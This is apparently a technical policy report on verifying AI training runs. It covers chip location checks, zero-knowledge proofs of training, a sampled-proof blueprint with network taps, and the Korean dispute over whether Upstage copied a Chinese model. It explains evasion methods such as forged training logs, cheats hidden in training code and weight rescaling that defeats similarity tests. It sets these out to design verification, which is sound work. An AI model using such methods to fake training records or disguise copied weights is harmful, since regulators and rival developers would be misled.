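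Hardware changes would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor in a tamper-proof case to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to replace enough of the old ones.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a project to make tampering visible, though not impossible, perhaps with seals, locks and cameras. It estimates that deployment could be possible within one to three years and that adapting existing methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, which is small for an industry of this size. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggests checking whether a processor already in the servers could do the monitoring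 after a firmware update, which would avoid the need for new hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against state-level attackers and the privacy of chip owners as open challenges.

The Chip Security Act, the legislation closest to passing, covers only location. It would require the US Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By mid-November, Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill.

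The Chip Security Act would require less than its name suggests. An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepts regular on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or signal-based location checks. None of these shows what a chip has computed. The version the committee approved gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it calls for "periodic" audits but not random ones. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, which would also defeat Shavit's sampling.

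To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The chip must sign its reply, or a device near the server could answer in its place. A stolen key would therefore defeat this check too. Tavenner reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check and found only physical inspections and timed signals to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

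The industry's position on feasibility is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him "of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

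MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that needs no chips trusted by both sides. Ordinary hardware does the heavy computing, while small, simple devices handle security-critical tasks such as hashing and comparing. The system collects evidence mainly by tapping the network between the machines, and checking the chips' memory is optional.

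## Checking a run without seeing its secrets

To re-run part of a training run, a verifier needs the data, code and weights for that part. Random sampling limits how much of the data the verifier sees, but it hardly protects the weights. A checkpoint from the last day of training is almost the finished model, so a trainer who lets a rival check one late segment gives that rival nearly the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers only checks that could keep models, data and code confidential. The trainer can give a mathematical proof of the run, both sides can guard the machines that re-run it, or special hardware can keep the secrets encrypted.

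### What a proof of training states

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An honest prover can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts, and a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. In the systems discussed here, the proof is also short and quick to check, however long the computation took.

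In the toy run, the trainer would publish commitments to the two examples, the starting weight and the final weight. It would then prove that it knows values matching these commitments, and that two training steps with a learning rate of 0.1 lead from the starting weight to the final one. The verifier would learn that this is true, but not that the examples were (1, 2) and (2, 3) or that the final weight is 0.72.

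The proof shows only that the run met the conditions in the statement. A trainer could just as easily prove the one-step run from 0 on the invented example (1, 7.2). The forged records in the earlier section had oddities that a person might notice in the log, such as a learning rate near zero. A zero-knowledge proof hides the log, so the verifier has to write a rule against each oddity into the statement beforehand.

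A developer can use the same technique to answer later questions about the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that a developer could compute any function of a hidden dataset, such as the share of medical records in it, and publish the result with a proof.

### How a proof checks a calculation

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes less work than computing it. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that A · B is a matrix C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and compares C · r with A · (B · r). C · r is (63, 143). B · r is (17, 23), and multiplying that by A also gives (63, 143). If the prover had claimed 23 instead of 22, C · r would start with 65 and the check would fail.

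This check, Freivalds' algorithm, multiplies a matrix by a vector three times instead of multiplying two matrices. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, it takes about 1/5,000 of the work of computing the full product. A prover who doesn't know the random vector r in advance can pass with a wrong product only by luck.

Proof systems for neural networks use related ideas. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the sumcheck protocol, which reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random questions, or about 30 rounds for a billion terms. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that every input-output pair appears in a table fixed beforehand. The prover carries out these checks on committed values, which the verifier never sees. A hash function can replace the verifier's random choices, which makes the proof a file that anyone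 can check later.

### The scale reached so far

In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature, on 262,144 records of 1,024 features each. Srivastava and colleagues repeated this task using re-execution, and training and auditing together took 7 seconds. Sun and Zhang (2023), in *zkDL*, proved training for image networks with up to tens of millions of weights.

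The Kaizen system (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, proving the 78,000 steps of the CIFAR runs would take more than two years. Srivastava and colleagues calculated that re-execution was about 220 times more efficient.

Later systems handle models with billions of weights mostly because they prove a different kind of training. VeriLoRA and VFT prove LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small add-on to it. The prover can therefore commit to the large model once, whereas in pretraining every weight changes at every step.

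| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image network, 10 million weights | One full training step | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Language model, 13 billion weights | One pass over 2,048 tokens, without training | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 122–249 seconds |
| VFT | Language model, 2,048 tokens | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
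| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Score of the finished model on 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language model, 13 billion weights | Score of the finished model on 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

Small fine-tuning jobs are therefore practical to prove. Proving 1,000 steps would take just under three days on one GPU at VeriLoRA's slowest speed, and five to nine hours on two to four GPUs at VFT's speeds. VFT can also fold the proofs for all the steps into a single certificate for the whole run.

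zkLLMPoT stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models", but it doesn't prove training. The trainer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The order matters because a trainer who knew the texts first could tune the model to them. The time doesn't depend on the length of the training run, and the prototype's figures cover only the main operations of the model. The method can support a claim about what a model can do, but a thief with a stolen checkpoint could pass the test as easily as the developer.

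### Rounding and cost

Two obstacles keep these results from extending to a proof of a large pretraining run. The first is that proof systems need exact arithmetic, while chips round. Suppose the machine from the earlier section, which keeps three significant digits, multiplies A, the single row (1, 1), by B, which has the rows (1, 0.004) and (0, 0.004). The honest product C is (1.00, 0.008). With r = (1, 1), C · r is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. In the other order, B · r is (1.00, 0.004), because 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and A times this also rounds to 1.00. The check rejects an honest result because its two calculations add the same numbers in different orders.

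Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, which in effect keeps a fixed number of decimal places. The proof then covers a slightly different run. With one decimal place, the toy run would go from 0 to 0.2 to 0.7, and the trainer would have a valid proof for a model that the chip never produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable when someone only uses a finished model, but not when the verifier wants to know which operations the chips carried out.

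The second obstacle is the amount of computation and memory the proofs need. Among the causes Xia and colleagues identify, proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 and 16, and the prover has to commit to every intermediate value, not just the weights. For one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the prover can use an 80-gigabyte chip only by handling the layers one at a time.

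The estimate that circulates in policy discussions, that proofs take 500,000 times as much computation as the ordinary calculation, is too high. It comes from a footnote by Baker and colleagues, who compare the normal speed of a model with 13 billion weights, 668 tokens per second, with zkLLM's 803 seconds, which they count as the time for one token. But the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, as Xia and colleagues point out. Corrected for this, the ratio is about 260. The true ratio is probably higher, because a model reads a prompt faster than it writes new text, but it is still far below 500,000. The estimate is also for running a model, though Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it for training.

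Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's overhead factor for fine-tuning at about 1,000. If that also held for pretraining, proving a $100 million run would cost $100 billion. The overhead is falling, at least for running models. The company Attestable can now prove the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens per second on one H100, about twenty times zkLLM's rate.

### A blueprint for the largest runs

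Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid both obstacles by proving only randomly chosen pieces of the run, with the chips' actual rounding. Nobody has built the system. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the trainer writes a private specification of one training step. It lists the layers, the number format, the order of additions, the division of work among the machines and the random seeds. The trainer publishes one hash covering the specification, the dataset and the starting weights, and the verifier commits to a secret random seed.
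2. The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The trainer performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the published hash to a calculation that the trainer could not have prepared.
3. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The trainer publishes them with a root for the new weights. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so the trainer can't later replace a step without breaking the chain.
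4. Taps on the cables between the machines hash the passing traffic independently of the trainer.
5. The verifier signs the end of the chain, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the trainer has to prove.
6. For each challenge, the trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the calculation on ordinary GPUs and feeds the results into a public proof program. The program does not repeat the training. It checks that these results match the published roots, that selected numbers follow from their inputs, and that data sent between machines match the hashes from the taps.

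The sixth step solves the rounding problem by recomputing a small sample of entries with the same rounding as the chip. In the example with the matrices A and B, the verifier might choose the entry 22, and the program would recompute 1 · 6 + 2 · 8. The verifier chooses 4,605 entries from each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all the chosen ones are right is about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of choosing a wrong one is about 0.5%.

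The taps are the outside check against invented runs. In the stronger version, the verifier installs its own device, which reads a copy of the signal. In the weaker version, the trainer's network cards hash the traffic using signed firmware, so the verifier has to trust the maker of the cards. Hashing also avoids the need to store all the traffic, which Baker and colleagues calculate could fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds for a single server.

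The trainer can also commit to limits in advance, for example on the total number of operations. Each proof then includes a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit. A developer could use this to show, without revealing the model's design, that a run stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Cheating on the total would be easier to catch than other deviations. Extra training steps would show up as extra rounds of traffic on the tapped cables. If the trainer secretly used α times as much data as it committed to, Q random checks of the input would expose this with probability

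P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks would catch a doubling of the data about 99% of the time, but catching a 10% increase with the same confidence would take 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking only the compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The checks cover only the declared run on the tapped machines.

### What the blueprint would cost and what it leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol would add 2–10% to the trainer's cost of pretraining a model with 405 billion weights. Most of the increase comes from making the arithmetic repeatable, which the section on re-execution describes. The hashing adds 0.5–1.5%, and more than 10,000 mostly small challenges would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget. They expect a deployable prototype to take about 36 months.

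These numbers are calculations, except for the overhead of repeatable arithmetic, which was measured on a much smaller model. The calculations assume a speed for the proof program that nobody has measured on this task. The cheap mix also contains only ten proofs of a complete step, at about $14,000 each. Checking 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million by the paper's own figure, above the top of the 2–10% range. Even this may be too low, because the calculation assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 test processed 491,520 tokens per step, and a training step for a model with 405 billion weights would process more.

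The paper compares the computation its method requires of the trainer with the estimate of 500,000 and claims an improvement of about five orders of magnitude. But that estimate is inflated, and it is for a proof of the complete run, while the paper's method checks only a sample of steps. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 steps misses all of them only about 0.004% of the time. But a single false step in a run of 100,000 has a 99% chance of going undetected. So although the blueprint hides the data better than re-execution does, it doesn't solve the backdoor problem.

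Several parts of the technology don't exist yet:

- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a training step with the chips' own rounding, even for a language model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest part of the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign it.
- The taps have to match network packets with the trainer's matrices. The standard NVIDIA communication software has no fixed public format for cutting matrices into packets.
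- Chips sometimes make undetected errors. A run of this size would probably contain 100 to 1,000 of them, and a check that landed on one would fail an honest trainer. A dishonest trainer could pass off deliberate changes as errors.

The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2, a small network sends each token to a few of many specialised parts, so the calculation isn't fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover how the model produced its own training data. The researchers suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers. When a run spans several data centres, it is unclear who would control the taps on each link. The taps also don't capture traffic between chips inside the same server,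 where much of the communication happens if several chips share one matrix. The researchers regard all four cases as extensions of the design, but have so far only outlined how to add them.

### Neutral machines and trusted hardware

Neither a neutral cluster nor trusted hardware needs new mathematics. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The verifier supplies and guards the machines, so the trainer can't falsify the results. The trainer controls everything that leaves the building, so the verifier can't take the secrets out. Operators pass through checks at the exit, and a metal enclosure may block radio signals. The cluster re-runs segments of the training at ordinary speed and ideally reports only whether the record passed.

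A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information. A model with 405 billion weights in 16-bit form contains about 6.5 trillion bits, so even a million answers could reveal at most about one part in six million of the model. Longer reports are riskier, since a few kilobytes can describe a valuable trick in the training method.

The trainer and the verifier also have to agree on the chips. To repeat the run exactly, the verifier wants the same type of chip the trainer used, and that chip may come from a company in the trainer's country. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would take about 10,000 times as much computation. Exact replay across chips from different makers, as in OPEN-1B, would make agreement easier but would slow training.

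If no person may read the code, the trainer can hide a cheat in it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that copies finished weights out of the dataset and writes them over the old ones. Re-executing the program would reproduce the same weights. The verifier could run automatic tests on the code, or have an AI system inspect it and then erase that system's memory. The blueprint instead allows only operations from a fixed list in its specification, and the proof program rejects anything else.

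With trusted hardware, or confidential computing, the trainer and the verifier send encrypted data to a chip that runs only a program they have both approved, and the chip signs the result. This is fast, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined for confidential safety tests. But the verifier must trust the chipmaker, and attackers with access to the machines have extracted the signing keys, as the previous section described. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024.

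Trusted hardware can also interfere with taps. If the chips encrypt the traffic between them, a tap without the keys can't compare that traffic with the trainer's record. Baker and colleagues suggest either giving the keys only to machines that the trainer oversees or switching the encryption off during normal operation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the taps to the boundary of the data centre, where they would hash everything that enters or leaves. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a guarded facility. The design aims to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of a secret run, since the run is of little use if the model can't get out. It also has to block hidden signals, such as those in the timing of packets or unused parts of their headers.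 The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What both sides have to trust | Cost of checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary re-execution | Data, code and weights of the checked steps | The verifier's discretion | About the same as the original steps | In use |
| Neutral cluster | Ideally, only pass or fail | The chips and the guards | Ordinary speed, plus construction and security | Proposed |
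| Trusted hardware | A signed result | The chipmaker and the secrecy of its keys | Close to ordinary speed | On sale, with known attacks |
| Proof of every step | Whether the statement is true | The cryptography and the proof software | About 1,000 times a fine-tuning step | Fine-tuning of up to 13 billion weights |
| 2026 blueprint | Length and rough size of the run, its declared limits, and the result of the sampled checks | The cryptography, the proof software and the taps | Estimated at 2–10% of the training cost | Proposed |

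If companies trust their own regulator, a neutral cluster is probably the most practical choice, since it can use existing tests and check far more steps for the same money. Rival governments can check the proof without each other's chips, but the taps still require some trust in equipment.

### Proofs that don't name the trainer

The blueprint's published hash covers the specification, the data, the starting weights and any promised limits, but not the trainer's name or any key belonging to the trainer. The only public key in the protocol belongs to the verifier, which signs the end of the chain. A complete set of valid proofs would therefore show that somebody carried out the sampled steps as specified, but not who did.

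A finished proof remains valid whoever presents it, so a company that obtains the file could show it to a third party as evidence of its own work. An operator could also give the sponsor everything needed to answer new challenges, and the sponsor could then pass as the trainer.

The trainer could fix part of this by adding its public key K to the first commitment:

h = H(H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(W₀) ∘ K)

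If the trainer also has to sign every entry in the chain with a private key, and every proof includes the matching public key K, nobody without the private key can present the record as their own. This would add almost no overhead. Like any signature, it would tie the run to a key and not to a person or company.

A trainer could prove that its key is on a list of licensed developers without revealing which one it is. The public would learn that a licensed developer trained the model, and a regulator could hold a sealed copy of the name. A rule that allows this has to specify who may unseal the name and when, because otherwise the proof would protect a hidden sponsor just as well as a trade secret.

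The physical parts of the scheme are less anonymous. The verifier needs access to a building to install a tap, and someone has to let it in. The network cards in the weaker version have device keys that identify particular machines. So even if the proof doesn't identify anyone, the verifier knows where the declared run took place and who operates the site.

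## Real disputes over which developer trained a model

In January 2026, South Korea's government had to decide whether a start-up called Upstage had trained its own language model or adapted a Chinese one. None of the protocols described so far was in use. Upstage answered the accusation with ordinary training logs and saved checkpoints, which it presented to an audience in Seoul. Its accuser apologised within two days.

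### The accusation

The South Korean government was running a contest to find the country's best home-grown AI models. According to The Star's *Korea kicks off AI Squid Game in bid to compete with US* (2026), judges eliminate teams every six months, and the state gives the surviving teams chips and datasets. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that the Ministry of Science and ICT required each team to do every step itself, from design to pretraining, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify.

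Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, wrote online that the model was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, whose weights the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had published. Sionic had entered the same contest and missed the final round, according to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That gave Ko a possible motive for the accusation, but the main figure he cited was roughly right.

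The figure was the cosine similarity between the LayerNorm weights of the two models. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through a network, to keep training stable, and then multiplies each of them by a trained weight. Each normalisation in these models has 4,096 such weights. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

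Proportional lists score 1, and unrelated lists whose values scatter evenly around zero score about 0. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives Ko's result as 96.8% in certain sections. Sionic's later account gives it as 0.99.

LayerNorm weights, however, start at 1 and mostly stay positive instead of scattering around zero, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (1.0, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.8, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though one is high where the other is low. The Pearson correlation applies the same formula after subtracting each list's average, which changes the lists to (0.1, −0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and gives a result of −1.

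### What Upstage showed

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented the company's evidence to about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reported that about 2,000 more watched the livestream at any one time. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, and compared the record to a "parenting diary". According to KoreaTechDesk, the training curves had the usual shape of a run from a random start. The loss began high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose.

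The high initial loss is useful evidence. An untrained model assigns roughly equal probability to every entry in its vocabulary, the list of text pieces it can produce, so its loss should be close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size. For Solar Open's 196,608 entries, that is about 12.2. A copy of a trained model would normally start far lower. But a copy given a new vocabulary would also start high, because the weights linking the vocabulary to the rest of the model would be new. Its loss would then fall much faster than an untrained model's, so the speed of the fall matters as much as the starting point.

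Kim also disputed the measure. He pointed out that language models in general have similar LayerNorm weights, and Upstage presented Pearson correlations that showed no matching pattern, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. The weights in dispute made up about 0.0004% of the model, since 48 layers with two normalisations each have about 393,000 such weights out of 102.6 billion. Kim argued that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because the comparison covered only LayerNorm weights. KoreaTechDesk then reported the 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched, rather than the share in dispute.

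The comparison of vocabularies was better evidence. Kim said that the other model's vocabulary had about 150,000 entries, about 80,000 of which were also in Solar Open's. He put this overlap at 41%, against more than 70% for vocabularies of the same family. That is the share of Solar Open's vocabulary. The share of the other model's is 53%, which is also below 70%. This supports the claim of independent training but doesn't establish it, because a developer can replace a model's vocabulary.

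Ko was partly right about the code. The program that runs the finished model contained open-source code from Zhipu, and Upstage corrected the licence notice. That program doesn't determine where the weights came from. In a later post, Ko also claimed that Upstage had reused most of GLM's training code. Kim replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so there was nothing to reuse.

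Ko apologised on 3 January according to Asia Business Daily, or on 2 January according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. He retracted his method, conceding that the cosine similarity of layer values could hardly show whether two models shared weights, but he did not claim to have checked Upstage's logs.

### How far the logs could be trusted

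The session was a weak test by the standards of the previous sections. Digital Today, Asia Business Daily and KoreaTechDesk do not report that Upstage had published a hash before the accusation or that anyone repeated a training step. Upstage chose what to show. The audience could ask questions, and experts did, according to the science minister, but asking about a loss curve is a weaker check than rerunning training steps.

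The timing gives limited protection against forgery. Upstage said that training had taken three months, so it could not have trained a second model in the day between the accusation and the session. But a crude forgery takes far less time, because a short script can generate a plausible loss curve and a forger can invent checkpoints to go with it, as Choi and colleagues did for GPT-2. A company that planned to enter a copied model would also have had months to prepare a false history for it.

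The software that kept the logs is the best candidate for outside evidence of the date. Upstage tracked its training runs with a service from the company Weights & Biases, whose article *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model* calls every run "verifiable and time-stamped". If the records went straight to Weights & Biases' servers during training, the company could confirm when each entry arrived, and Upstage could not easily have backdated them. If Upstage ran the software on its own machines, the timestamps can be trusted only as far as Upstage can. The article, a customer story written to sell the product, doesn't say where the software ran.

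The claimed run does at least fit the claimed hardware. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage's Solar team describes 480 NVIDIA B200 chips and a plan to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months. The model uses about 12 billion of its weights for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, which gives

6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations

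Even at the speed of the older H100, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 480 chips could perform 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The run would have needed 39% of that, and the B200 is faster, so the account is feasible. A false account could be equally feasible, but the calculation would have exposed one that claimed too few chips or too little time.

The chips came through the government's project, so whoever operated them would probably have usage records independent of Upstage. Those records may be the most underused evidence in the case. If Upstage had only fine-tuned a copy, hundreds of state-funded chips would have been idle or used for something else for most of three months. None of the three outlets mentions anyone consulting the records.

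Upstage's case was persuasive because it combined the logs with evidence that anyone could check. Both models' weights were public, so outsiders could compare them without Upstage's help. Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at the internet company Kakao, publicly concluded that Solar Open was not derived from GLM-4.5-Air. Sionic then repeated its analysis with a better measure and withdrew its original technical conclusion. Upstage also had a lot to lose by lying, since it was aiming for a stock-market listing and competing for public money against rivals who knew the technology.

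The government's verdict adds less evidence. On 15 January, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong announced that Upstage had passed. According to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials had checked the teams' technical reports and found that Upstage had designed the model and trained the weights itself. A technical report is the developer's own description, and the published version of Upstage's is dated 5 January, four days after the accusation. Experts criticised how Upstage had credited its references, but treated this as a matter of ethics. Upstage reached the final stage of the contest in August, according to 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*. The ministry plans to pick two winners in early 2027.

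Upstage could have made a better test possible by publishing one hash of its weights per week during training. About thirteen hashes would have committed the company to one history of the whole run before anyone had a reason to doubt it. The ministry could then have chosen ten checkpoints at random, trained from each for an hour on the logged data, and compared the loss at every step with the logged curve. This would have taken ten hours on the same cluster, less than 0.5% of the length of the run. Upstage would have had to show some of its data to the officials, but not to the public.

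### When the weights do match

In the same contest, Naver Cloud, a unit of South Korea's largest internet company, entered a model that handles both images and text. Its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers the rest of the model can use, was nearly identical to one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Korea Times' *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* gives a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%. Subtracting the averages, which removed nearly all the similarity in Upstage's case, made almost no difference here.

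According to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*, Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder and weights, and had already disclosed in its technical report that it used existing open weights. Nobody disputed the facts, so a training log would not have helped. Naver argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry eliminated it from the project because it had used the weights without training them further.

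In both cases, the ministry relied heavily on the companies' candour. It had Naver's written admission, and public weights that supported Upstage's written denial. A team that had borrowed weights, disguised them and kept quiet would have been much harder to catch.

### How weight comparisons work

Separately trained networks end up with different weights, but fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy stays recognisably close to its source. A comparison test measures the distance between two models' weights to check whether they are too close for the models to have been trained independently.

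The result means little without a baseline for unrelated models. The distances that Fang and colleagues measured between separately trained ResNet-20 models correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.17, so that score between two such networks would not be evidence of copying.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* supplied this baseline. It added INTELLECT-3, which another developer had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model. The table gives the results for one set of LayerNorm weights, at the layer where each pair's cosine similarity was highest.

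| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tuned from it | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | None | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | None | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Ko's original measure could not distinguish the disputed pair from unrelated models, but the Pearson correlation separates the known copy from everything else by a wide margin. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a chance correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in either direction, and nearly all such correlations fall within 0.05 of zero. The correlation between Solar Open and GLM stayed in that range at every layer.

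Sionic also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case Upstage had shifted or reordered the layers. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for layers in different positions. Another check ruled out frozen LayerNorm weights as the reason INTELLECT-3 matched GLM. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of these weights in the first three layers, but by very small amounts.

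These tests can falsely accuse an independent developer or miss a copy. Estimating the false alarm rate requires many pairs of models known to be unrelated. Sionic had three pairs that included Phi, and two of those were nearly the same comparison, since INTELLECT-3 is almost GLM. With no false alarms in three tests, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The wide gap between 0.02 and 1.0 makes a mistake about a plain copy much less likely than that figure suggests, but this study could not show a court that the rate is as low as one in a thousand.

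Missed copies are the greater worry, because a thief can disguise a model without training it. The network multiplies each LayerNorm weight by the weights of the next layer, so only their product affects the output. For example, a thief can change a LayerNorm weight from 0.5 to 0.8 and the next weight from 0.8 to 0.5, and the product is still 0.4. Rescaling weights this way by random factors throughout the model would destroy the Pearson correlation but leave the model's behaviour the same, apart from rounding. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that Solar Open is not a plain fine-tuned copy of GLM, but it would be weak evidence against a deliberately disguised copy. Sionic concedes that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another.

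More robust tests compare things that such rearrangements don't affect. Sionic points to two methods from academic research, HuRef and REEF. HuRef relies on the directions of weight vectors, which change little during fine-tuning. REEF compares what the models compute by means of centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester feeds the same texts to both models and records their internal activations. For each model, the tester then builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, centres the two tables K and L so that their rows and columns average zero, and calculates

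CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is the cosine formula again, applied to the tables. If a thief renumbers a layer's channels, the activations for any two texts stay equally similar, so the tables don't change. Independent models that learned from similar text may also arrange it in similar ways, so CKA needs a baseline too.

None of these measures shows which model was copied from the other. Solar Open would be exactly as similar to GLM if Zhipu had copied Upstage, so the order has to be established from dates. The measures also don't identify who did the work. A match shows that one model derives from the other or that both have a common ancestor, and anyone who downloaded the original could have fine-tuned the copy.

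A developer can also start from random weights and train on text that an existing model has written, and the result will look independent in a weight comparison. Of the 20 trillion tokens for Solar Open, 4.5 trillion were synthetic, and Upstage used machine-learning models in producing them. Training on synthetic text is common and did not break the contest's rule, which concerned weights. A training log could show where such text came from if it also covered how the data was made. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued to Digital Today that the contest should focus less on training from scratch and more on whether a developer has the right to modify and run the model independently. A contract or licence would be better evidence of that right than a log or a weight comparison.

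### Releases that outsiders can replay

Upstage published Solar Open's final weights and a technical report but not its training code, so outsiders could compare the model with others but could not repeat any part of its training. Some developers publish enough for outsiders to do this, which would give them another way to check a disputed claim about who trained a model.

Choi and colleagues ran their memorisation test on Pythia using only files that its developers had made public. A skeptic could do the same, or train from one public checkpoint towards the next. OPEN-1B allows a stricter check because its training steps can be repeated exactly. Anyone who suspected that its trainer had copied another model could pick a step without warning, rerun it and compare the result with the published hash.

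A public record also makes the date easier to establish. Once other people have downloaded the checkpoints, the developer can't alter the history without contradicting copies it doesn't control. But if the developer releases everything on the last day, outsiders have to rely on re-execution to check the months before. Publishing each checkpoint as the run produces it would avoid this problem.

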